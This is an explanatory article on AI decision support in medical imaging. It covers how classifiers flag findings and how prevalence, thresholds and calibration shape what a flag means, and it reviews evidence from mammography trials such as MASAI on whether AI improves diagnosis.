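# AI decision support in medical imaging and diagnosis: how physicians keep the decision and how they are trained to use it

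## What does an imaging classifier tell a physician, and what does the physician still decide?

AI decision support is software that gives a clinician a finding, a score or a suggestion about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. In medical imaging the software is usually a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to assign a case to a category, such as "clot" or "no clot". The output usually goes to a radiologist, a physician who specialises in interpreting scans. Researchers call anyone in that role a reader.

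Most medical AI on the American market is for radiology. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised 1,430 AI devices between September 1995 and December 2025, and its radiology panel reviewed 1,094 of them, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. In 2025 alone the agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. A manufacturer gets clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market, without necessarily showing that patients fare better with it.

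Device counts are a poor measure of use. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 75% of British radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, and that 58% used it to help radiologists find features of interest on scans. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 17% of American physicians across all specialties reported using AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The British and American figures are not really comparable, because the American survey counts individual doctors rather than departments, and many of those doctors do not interpret scans for a living.

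### From labelled scans to a flag

A classifier starts as a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that hold no information about disease. Developers collect scans and have experts label each one. During training, the classifier turns a scan into a number, and the training program compares that number with the expert's label and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next output closer. After many thousands of these corrections, the output tracks whatever patterns in the pixels go along with the label, without anyone having written a rule for what a clot looks like. Imaging tools commonly use a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the image to detect edges and contrasts, then combines these layer by layer into larger shapes.

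A classifier can report only the kinds of finding that were labelled in its training data. A network trained only to find clots has no output for a tumour in the same scan, however obvious the tumour is.

Given a new scan, the network returns a score, often between 0 and 1. A higher score means a closer match to the scans that experts labelled positive. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of disease only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the scans scoring near 0.8 show the disease. The developer or the hospital picks a threshold, and the system flags cases that score above it.

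At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, sometimes sharply. In 2024 the FDA cleared a tool from the company Aidoc for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Aidoc had tested it on 499 scans from six American sites and reported results at five thresholds. Three senior radiologists determined that 214 of the scans contained a clot and 285 did not. The counts below are calculated from Aidoc's reported percentages.

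| Threshold setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Clots missed, of 214 | False flags, of 285 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 99.53% | 86.67% | 1 | 38 |
| More sensitive | 97.66% | 91.93% | 5 | 23 |
| Default | 94.39% | 94.39% | 12 | 16 |
| More specific | 91.59% | 96.49% | 18 | 10 |
| Most specific | 85.98% | 98.25% | 30 | 5 |

The network and the scans are the same in every row. In the top row, the network finds 29 more clots than in the bottom row but raises 33 more false alarms. Which result a hospital should prefer is a medical judgement about the harm of missed clots and false alarms. A yes-or-no flag alone doesn't show which trade-off was chosen.

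The chance that a flagged patient has the disease also depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have it. Prevalence was 43% in Aidoc's test set, far higher than in hospital practice.

### One scan, from the order to the signed report

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes how one FDA-cleared detection tool, from an unnamed vendor, works at a large academic health system that introduced it at eight sites between 2019 and 2022.

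The process begins when a physician, often in the emergency department, suspects a clot in a patient with chest pain or shortness of breath and orders a CT scan of the lung arteries. By choosing whom to scan, physicians also determine the prevalence of clots among those scanned. Radiologists at this health system diagnosed a clot in 10.2% of these scans. Contrast dye makes the blood vessels appear bright white, and a clot shows up as a dark gap inside a vessel, somewhere in hundreds of cross-sectional images.

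The software analyses the scan as it enters the reading queue, using a convolutional network trained on more than 15,000 expert-annotated scans. The radiologist receives a binary answer, clot detected or no clot detected, rather than a score. If the answer is positive, the software moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays a bright orange alert. The alert previews the key slice with a heat map that colours the region that looks suspicious. If the answer is negative, the scan keeps its place in the queue and gets a grey indicator.

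The radiologist first decides whether to look at the alert at all. The typical radiologist in the study hovered over the preview for about a third of the notifications. The radiologist then decides whether the dark patch under the heat map is a clot or an artefact caused by patient movement or badly timed dye. Scans with these defects deserve particular suspicion because developers may leave them out of their tests, as Aidoc did in the test described above. The heat map shows only where to look and gives no reason that the radiologist could check other than by looking at the same spot.

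The radiologist also reads the rest of the scan, looking for clots the software did not flag and for any other disease in the chest. The radiologist judges how serious the clot is, for instance by checking whether the right side of the heart has enlarged from pumping against the blockage. A trainee may write a preliminary report, but an attending radiologist, the senior physician responsible for the case, reviews and signs it. The signed report gives the diagnosis, which may contradict the software, as it did for roughly one flagged scan in six. The treating physician then decides about blood thinners, considering the report along with everything else about the patient.

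### Four device types, four questions

US regulations divide this kind of radiology software into four types, which are easiest to tell apart by the question each one answers. The table paraphrases the definitions in *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* of the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules.

| Device type | Question | Output | Left to the physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (CADe) | Where on this image might something be wrong? | Marks or highlights on parts of the image | The full review and the diagnosis |
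| Diagnosis (CADx) | How suspicious of cancer is this lesion? | Information that characterises the lesion | The diagnosis and the patient's management |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Is there a finding, where is it, and what is it like? | Presence, location and characteristics of a fracture, lesion or other finding | A complete review, including the patient's history, and the decisions that follow |
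| Triage (CADt) | Which scan should someone read first? | A notification that a time-sensitive case is waiting | The reading of every scan, flagged or not |

A detection tool searches the whole image for lesions, while a diagnosis tool scores a suspicious finding that the physician has already picked out. The FDA relied on this distinction when it rejected a petition to exempt many such devices from premarket review. According to Carey, the agency held that the methods for evaluating one type do not carry over to the other.

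The type of tool also determines what its clearance shows. For a detection or diagnosis tool, the manufacturer has to show that readers perform better with it. For a triage tool, the manufacturer has to show effective triage, such as a shorter wait before someone opens the urgent scans. A cleared triage tool may well be accurate, but its clearance does not establish that radiologists who use it find more clots.

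The definition of triage software bars it from directing attention to a specific location in the original image or removing cases from the queue. Aidoc's tool stays well within that definition. Its notification shows an unmarked, low-quality grey preview captioned as not for diagnostic use, and the clinician must open the full images. The heat map at the academic health system is closer to detection because it marks a location, though it does so on a preview slice. A radiologist who has seen the coloured patch will presumably look there first, whatever the software's legal category.

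### When the physician sees the output

The same output can reach a physician at different times. In one arrangement, the radiologist reads the scan unaided, forms an opinion, and only then sees the AI's marks and revises if necessary. This keeps the first opinion independent but requires a second look at the images. Breast radiologists seem to like this arrangement, as AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch* reports that they preferred the marks to appear at the end of the preset sequence of images, after their own review.

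Another arrangement shows the marks alongside the images from the start. This saves a pass through the scan, but the radiologist never forms an opinion before seeing the AI's marks.

The AI may instead only change the order in which radiologists read the cases. This lets them read each scan without any marks, but a radiologist who finds a scan at the top of the list under an orange alert knows the software's answer before opening the first image.

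A tool may not work in practice as its designers intended. The lung-clot tool sorted cases by reordering the queue, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that for the median radiologist, 99.7% of the alerts arrived after they had already opened the case. When the alert did come first, the median head start was 8.8 minutes. Most of the time, then, the tool worked as a check alongside the reading, and anyone who evaluated it only as a way to reach urgent patients sooner would have misjudged it.

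All of these arrangements require work from the physician. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage algorithms can slow radiologists down because someone has to check whether each detection is real. AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* reports that the British census found AI was not reducing radiologists' overall workload, partly because implementing and monitoring the tools takes staff that departments lack.

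### How language models differ

A language model is trained on text and can answer questions and propose diagnoses in prose. A physician might type in a patient's history, examination and blood results and get back a list of possible diseases with an argument for each. The input is usually text, whereas an imaging classifier works from pixels. The output is also open-ended. The lung-clot tool can only be right or wrong about a clot, while a language model may name any disease, leave one out, or recommend a test nobody had considered. It therefore has no single sensitivity or specificity until a researcher fixes the question and the list of acceptable answers.

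Text from a chatbot-style tool usually has no calibrated score behind it. The tool may write "most likely" or even "90%", but such estimates are part of the generated text and mean little until someone has compared many of them with what the patients turned out to have. These tools can also generate false content, a risk that the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) specifically identifies.

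In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA always treats software that analyses a medical image for a medical purpose as a device. Software that works from other medical information can fall outside device regulation if it meets several conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. A physician may therefore be using text-based advice that no regulator has examined. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI (models that produce new text or images).

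Imaging software is starting to draft reports as well as flag findings. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the FDA had granted breakthrough device designation to its software that analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own report-drafting software that November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation speeds up development and review but does not authorise sale. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate generative devices, which it thinks may bring risks that other AI devices do not. With a drafted report, the radiologist has to check every sentence and look for omissions, rather than judge one flag.

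### Following advice and rejecting it

A physician can misuse AI advice in two ways. Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong. For example, the software misses a clot, and the radiologist, reassured by the grey indicator, signs a report of no clot. Under-reliance is rejecting or discounting advice that is right, as when a radiologist dismisses a correct orange alert as another false alarm. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. It can affect a physician who would have read the scan correctly without the software.

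These terms are easy to apply once the true diagnosis is known, but the physician at the workstation does not know it yet. Petitioners who wanted the FDA to exempt devices from review argued that radiologists readily notice changes in a device's performance simply by looking at the images. Carey recounts that the agency disagreed, citing screening mammography, where a physician often cannot definitively tell a true flag from a false one without a biopsy.

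## What must a physician know to interpret a score or a flag?

To work out how likely an alert is to be right, a physician needs the tool's sensitivity and specificity, which manufacturers publish, and the prevalence of the disease among the hospital's own patients, which has to come from elsewhere. Ignoring prevalence can make the estimate wrong by a factor of more than ten.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of a flag

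In an illustrative example, 10,000 women attend breast screening, 60 of them have cancer, and the AI tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The prevalence is realistic. *A universal translator for AI scores* (Chung, Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) used 130,712 screening mammograms that included 907 cancers, or about 69 per 10,000.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 994 | 1,048 |
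| Not flagged | 6 | 8,946 | 8,952 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The physician needs to know the positive predictive value, the share of flagged women who have cancer. Here it is 54 out of 1,048, or about 5%. Healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 166 to 1, so even a 10% error rate among the healthy produces far more false alarms than true findings. The intuitive answer, 90%, is the share of women with cancer whom the tool flags. A missing flag is much more informative here, since only about 1 in 1,500 unflagged women has cancer.

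If half the women had cancer, the same tool's flags would be right 90% of the time. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, note that studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly have a prevalence of about 50%, which keeps the number of scans manageable. Their example is a cleared tool that looks for lung clots on scans ordered for other reasons, with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. At a hospital where 3% of such scans show a clot, 63% of its flags would be false alarms, even though the tool is right about 95% of scans. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when disease is rare, since a tool that never flagged anyone in the screening example would be 99.4% accurate.

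In practice, most of a tool's alerts can be false even when its sensitivity and specificity are high. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* describes a study of more than 3,000 cancer patients having routine scans, in which a clot-detection tool had a sensitivity of 97.3% and a specificity of 97.7%. Of its 104 alerts, 68 were false.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Drawing up a table for every patient is slow. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one multiplication if the physician works in odds, meaning the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

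*odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds of disease. For a flag, it is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which is how many times as often the tool flags a person with the disease as a person without it. For the absence of a flag, it is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity. In the mammography example, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9. The odds of disease are 60 to 9,940 before the result and 540 to 9,940 after it, which gives a probability of 540 ÷ 10,480, the same 5%.

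Suppose a lung-clot tool has 88% sensitivity and 86% specificity. *Deep learning for pulmonary embolism detection on computed tomography pulmonary angiogram* (Soffer, Klang and colleagues, 2021) reports these averages from five retrospective studies. Suppose also that 15% of the scanned patients have a clot.

- Before the result, the odds are 0.15 ÷ 0.85 = 0.176.
- A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.88 ÷ 0.14 = 6.3. The odds rise to 1.11, a probability of about 53%.
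- No flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.12 ÷ 0.86 = 0.14. The odds fall to 0.025, a probability of about 2.4%.

A flag from this tool is therefore close to a coin toss, though it has more than tripled the probability of a clot.

The starting figure varies even within one organisation. At the academic health system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists diagnosed clots in 6.9% of scans at one site and 11.3% at another. With the tool above, a flag would mean a 32% chance of a clot at the first site and 44% at the second.

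It also varies between patients, and the physician has information about the patient that the tool lacks. Someone with a swollen leg and a previous clot might have a 40% chance of a clot in the lungs before anyone looks at the scan. A flag raises that to 81%, and no flag lowers it to 8.5%, which is still too high for most physicians to send the patient home. The calculation assumes that the tool is as sensitive for this patient as for the average one. That may not be true, because tools tend to miss small abnormalities more often than large ones.

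The 88% and 86% figures are also old, and Soffer and colleagues judged most of the studies to have a high risk of bias. In *Performance of FDA-Approved AI Algorithms in Detecting Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (2025), DePry, Parmar and colleagues pooled six later studies of two FDA-cleared tools and found 93% sensitivity and 98% specificity. At 15% prevalence, a flag from such a tool would mean an 89% chance of a clot instead of 53%.

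A physician can't learn from the pooled average what a flag means at their own hospital, because specificity ranged from 94.8% to 99.9% across the six studies. This means that between 5.2% and 0.1% of clot-free patients had false alarms. The likelihood ratio is calculated by dividing by this false-alarm rate, so a small difference in specificity can change the ratio a lot. Five of the six studies tested the same company's product, so differences between products cannot explain most of the spread.

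### Adding the physician's own reading

The radiologist now opens the flagged scan and sees a clot. Suppose this radiologist's readings have 90% sensitivity and 91% specificity, so that a reading of "clot" has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the radiologist's errors are independent of the tool's, the two likelihood ratios multiply. The flag had raised the odds of a clot to 1.11, and the reading raises them to 11.1, a probability of about 92%. Without the flag, the same reading would have given a probability of 64%.

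Independence here means that, among patients with a clot, the radiologist is no more likely to miss it when the tool has missed it. It also means that, among patients without a clot, the radiologist is no more likely to see one when the tool has raised a false alarm.

A radiologist who copies the flag breaks this condition completely. The copied reading will be "clot" whether or not a clot is there, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 53%. The alert can also influence a reading only partly. Suppose a radiologist reading alone would wrongly see a clot in 9% of clot-free scans, but the orange alert raises that to 45% in scans the tool has falsely flagged. If sensitivity stays at 90%, the reading's likelihood ratio drops to 2.

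| How the radiologist arrived at "clot" | Likelihood ratio of the reading, once the tool has flagged | Probability of a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 92% |
| Swayed by the flag | 2 | 69% |
| By copying the flag | 1 | 53% |

The signed report looks the same in every row, and agreement rates don't distinguish the rows either. Radiologists and the tool in the Goldsmith-Pinkham study agreed on 96.7% of scans, but they could have been independently right or wrong together.

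The stakes are higher for missed disease. This tool misses clots in 120 of 1,000 patients who have them. A radiologist who reads every scan independently and misses 10% of clots would overlook 12 of those 120. A radiologist who accepts every grey indicator would overlook all 120, more than the 100 the same radiologist would have missed without the software.

Two readers can fail on the same scans even if neither copies the other, because some scans are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) compares this to a classic software experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than expected by chance. The paper also cites evidence from mammography that lesions radiologists find difficult are difficult for AI too.

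Other findings suggest that AI and human readers make different errors. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, the breast cancers that AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, against 21 mm for those that human readers missed. But the researchers chose these 26 cancers because AI and humans had disagreed about them, so the study can't show how often both miss the same cancer. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* counted the overlap in a pilot with 30 cases. The AI did badly on seven cases, most radiologists got six wrong, and one case was in both groups. Independent errors would overlap on about one case, so the result is consistent with independence, but 30 cases are too few to rule out most other possibilities.

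Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure for themselves how often clinicians and AI err on the same cases. Clinicians would record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, and the AI would receive the same information. Assessors would then count the cases that only the clinician got wrong, that only the AI got wrong, and that both got wrong. In their worked example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong on 9.5% and the AI on 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many. They propose the method for language models, but it works for any classifier.

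Measuring shared errors takes many cases. The paper suggests rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors, and requires a sample large enough to be sure. By its calculation, a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could collect that many cases with a confirmed diagnosis. To the authors' knowledge, no one has published a count of shared errors from a hospital deploying a language model.

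A physician who ignores the overlap counts the same evidence twice. In the copying example, the radiologist who treats the reading as independent believes the chance of a clot is 92% when the evidence supports 53%. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their mathematical model, the benefit of assistance is what the AI adds to the information the person already has, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes decisions worse even though its output is informative, but a more capable AI can outweigh the penalty. When the overlap is high, either the person alone or the AI alone does better than the person assisted by the AI. The model describes someone who ignores the overlap entirely, and real physicians presumably notice some of it.

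Language models can also copy the physician. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. When a model returns a diagnosis that the physician typed in, its agreement may add very little evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

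### Choosing a threshold

Each sensitivity and specificity given so far applies at a single threshold. The five settings of Aidoc's lung-clot tool, described earlier, show the effect of changing the threshold at a given prevalence. In 1,000 scans with the health system's overall clot rate of 10.2%, the most sensitive setting would miss fewer than one clot and raise about 120 false alarms, and 46% of its flags would be right. The most specific setting would miss about 14 clots and raise about 16 false alarms, and 85% of its flags would be right. A radiologist who moves between hospitals with different settings should therefore respond differently to the same orange alert.

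A hospital can turn its judgement about the harm of each error into a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the disease. The expected harm is *p* times the harm of a miss if the tool does not flag the patient, and (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false alarm if it does. The tool should therefore flag whenever the odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If missing a clot is 20 times as harmful as a needless alert, the cut-off is odds of 1 to 20, a probability just under 5%. For a suspected brain tumour, a false alarm can be the more harmful error, as Klontzas and colleagues point out, because it may lead to an unnecessary biopsy or brain surgery. They warn against setting the threshold with the popular Youden index, which weights sensitivity and specificity equally and so ignores these harms. Some products do not let the hospital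 change the threshold.

Extreme thresholds can make a tool look better than it is. Chung and colleagues calculated two error rates at each threshold of an open-source breast cancer program: the share of flagged women who did not have cancer and the share of unflagged women who did. At the lowest thresholds, 99.27% of flags were false, almost exactly what flagging women at random would produce. At the highest, only 61% of flags were false, but 0.65% of the unflagged women had cancer, barely below the 0.69% in the whole group. These figures imply that the high threshold caught only around 6% of the cancers.

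### What a calibrated score would mean

The threshold rule above uses probabilities, so a hospital can apply it directly to a tool's scores only if those scores are calibrated. Researchers check calibration with measures such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for no disease), so lower is better.

Besides being calibrated, a useful tool must discriminate, which means giving higher scores to people with the disease than to people without it. A tool that gave every woman in the screening example a score of 0.006 would be perfectly calibrated, since 0.6% of them have cancer, but useless. A tool can also discriminate well and still be badly calibrated.

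A score that is well calibrated in one population can also be poorly calibrated in another. Suppose a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of disease in a test set where half the patients have it. The score raises the odds of disease from 1 to 4, so its likelihood ratio is 4. At a hospital with 3% prevalence, the same score means an 11% chance.

Scales differ between products as well. In *Is a score enough?*, Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) compare one mammography program that scores from 1 to 10 with another that reports percentages, and point out that a software update can change what a score of 3 means without the radiologist knowing. They propose showing each score with its local error rates. A radiologist might learn, for example, that 98% of women scoring 0.2 or higher do not have cancer, and that 0.24% of women scoring below 0.2 have cancer. Each rate is an average for everyone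 on one side of the cutoff, so a woman who scores exactly 0.2 is at lower risk than the flagged group as a whole. The proposal is still a hypothesis, which they have not yet tested with radiologists.

Language models that interpret images can give confidence scores that are far from their actual accuracy. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, on three sets of questions about medical images. On the hardest set, it answered 24% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 66 percentage points. Extra training reduced the gap considerably, but on that set the model's confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

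### How a cleared tool fails in a new place

A probability calculated with Bayes' rule is only as accurate as the sensitivity and specificity used, and both can change with the scanner or the patients. Each manufacturer's machine produces slightly different images. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, researchers ran one algorithm on images from three devices. Giving each device its own threshold cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third and improved screening performance. Even then, the AI would have sent at least twice as many cases to the radiologists' joint review as the existing programme did.

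A hospital's patients can differ from those a tool was tested on in ways that look like disease. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) describes how a cleared tool for detecting bleeding in the brain performed on 844 consecutive emergency scans at a Danish hospital. Its specificity was 74%, compared with the 94.3% the manufacturer had reported. Of the 203 false alarms, 71 came from thickening of the membrane around the brain and 58 from calcium deposits in a normal structure, both of which look bright on a scan, as fresh blood does. Such deposits become more common with age, and the median patient was 67. A first-year trainee reading the same scans had higher sensitivity and specificity than the tool. The scans date from 2021, and the manufacturer has since released a version with better reported results, so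 these figures don't describe the current product. They still show that a tool can perform worse in a hospital than its manufacturer reported.

The type of scan matters too. In *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues (2026) studied Aidoc's tool at a Dublin hospital, where it was used to look for unsuspected clots in the lungs on routine CT scans. The contrast dye in these scans is often timed for other organs. The tool found 21 of the 32 clots (65.6%) on the scans it analysed. It found 7 of 9 on scans taken in the late arterial phase and 9 of 16 on those taken in the venous phase, though with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance.

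In the Dublin study, the software also failed to analyse 21.3% of the eligible scans, partly because the hospital's system did not send it certain scan types. Three of the unanalysed scans showed clots. A radiologist who sees no alert may not be able to tell whether the tool cleared the scan or never received it. If the tool never received the scan, the missing alert has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no reassurance.

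A tool can also work well on average but badly for a group that was underrepresented in its training data. Suppose 5% of the women with cancer belong to such a group, and the tool catches 60% of their cancers and 92% of everyone else's. Its overall sensitivity is still 90.4%. An ordinary study would not reveal the problem, because if 60 of 10,000 screened women had cancer, only about three of those 60 would belong to this group.

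There is little evidence on how AI performance varies between demographic groups. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 British mammograms, found no systematic differences between groups. But none of the studies in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a literature review, reported performance by ethnicity as a subgroup chosen in advance. So for many products, a physician has no performance figure for the patient's own group.

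Shortcuts are harder to spot, because the tool can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain when the X-ray is taken, so a network trained on such images can score well by recognising the drain. It would then do worst on untreated patients, who need the alert most. A heat map that highlights the drain might reveal the shortcut.

Another way to detect a shortcut is to remove the real evidence and test the model again. Patterns in the wording or order of answer options can often give the answer away, so Senoglu and colleagues tested image-reading language models with a black image in place of the medical one, leaving the question and options unchanged. If a model still answers correctly, it has not been using the image. A hospital should be equally suspicious of an imaging classifier that stays accurate when the diseased part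 of the scan is covered.

Finally, a tool that works when it is installed may not keep working, because its performance can change over time. This change is called drift, and *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists changes in patients, scanners, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards among its causes. *Ten Years* describes a regional screening programme in the UK in which the AI, at the manufacturer's threshold, would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%, but a software upgrade to the mammography machines, not the AI, then roughly tripled the rate. The programme needed a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software.

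That failure was easy to notice because anyone can count flags without knowing the diagnoses. A slow fall in sensitivity is more dangerous because the flags only become rarer, and the missed cancers may not be found for years.

### Predicting a tool's errors before using it

The American College of Radiology (ACR) has built a calculator that lets a practice predict how a commercial tool will perform given how common the disease is among its own patients. The calculator is part of AI Central, the college's searchable catalogue of FDA-cleared imaging products. According to an ACR account of the college's 2026 annual meeting, it also factors in how observed or reported performance compares with the vendor's figures.

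The Danish brain-bleed study shows why that comparison is essential. In two earlier studies of the tool, 52% of scans showed a bleed. At that prevalence, with the manufacturer's 89.9% sensitivity and 94.3% specificity, about 94% of flags would be right. Only 7.5% of the Danish scans showed a bleed, which lowers the expected share to 56%, or 57 true flags and 45 false ones. The hospital got 55 true flags and 203 false ones, so only 21% were right. The difference in prevalence accounts for about half of the fall from 94% to 21%. The rest came from a loss of specificity that nobody could have calculated from the manufacturer's numbers.

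Bernstein and colleagues recommend that hospitals run a tool on their own past scans before relying on its error rates. However, few hospitals see enough disease to measure a tool's misses precisely. Three months of emergency scans in Denmark contained only 63 bleeds, so the tool's true sensitivity could be anywhere between 76.5% and 94.4%. The ACR's Assess-AI registry could help because it collects data on how imaging tools perform across practices after installation.

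## Do physicians diagnose better with AI than without it?

Sensitivity and specificity measure how the software performs on its own. To learn whether it helps patients, researchers have to compare physicians who use it with physicians who don't. Breast screening has the longest record of such comparisons, and the software did poorly in the first ones.

### The first mammography software

The US FDA first approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, and by 2002 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, covered its use. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

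The evidence on computer-aided detection (CAD) came after most customers had bought it. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied community mammography facilities between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD than without it. They measured accuracy using the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. A radiologist who finds more cancers only by recalling more women for further tests moves along the same curve, which does not count as greater accuracy. A 2011 study found that radiologists with CAD had lower specificity because they recalled more women. Their sensitivity did not improve, and the invasive tumours they found were no smaller or earlier in stage. Another large study, by Lehman and colleagues (2015), also found no gain in accuracy.

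False marks are one likely reason. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers at prior negative screening mammograms*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without CAD. The software made 340 marks, nearly three per woman, and marked at least one spot in 73 of the 89 women without cancer. It correctly marked 16 of the 31 cancers. With CAD, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of women who had it, compared with 32.2% without CAD. They also recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings, compared with 16.9%, and all 19 recalled more women with CAD than without it.

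A quarter of the women in that test had cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in real screening. At the same rate of marking, a radiologist in real screening would see hundreds of false marks for each true one and might well learn to dismiss them all. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, responded to the dispute over CAD by calling for better-designed systems, but still expected the technology to become more important.

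### The MASAI trial

Fenton and colleagues observed clinics that chose whether to buy the software, so the clinics may have differed in other ways. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, as European guidelines recommend, and the other half had AI-supported reading.

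Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the AI procedure in the trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Transpara, a commercial system, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% as "extra high risk", and radiologists were to recall the women with flagged mammograms unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

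Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists turned the marks on only after a first look without them. Unlike the old CAD, the software marked only about 30% of mammograms, a limit the developers set so that false marks would not distract radiologists.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, interval cancer, after two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

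| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

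The Swedish screening procedure, which uses AI, found 29% more cancers than screening without AI, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. This is strong evidence that it works at least as well as the procedure it would replace. It doesn't show how much AI helps an individual radiologist, because the number of readings also differed, averaging about 1.15 per woman with AI and 2.07 without it.

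That matters for the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. In an interview for *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer* (Hall, 2026), the American breast radiologist Amy Patel therefore questioned whether the result would carry over. A Korean study called AI-STREAM is closer to American practice because it took place in a programme with single reading, though it did not randomise women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI-STREAM detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls.

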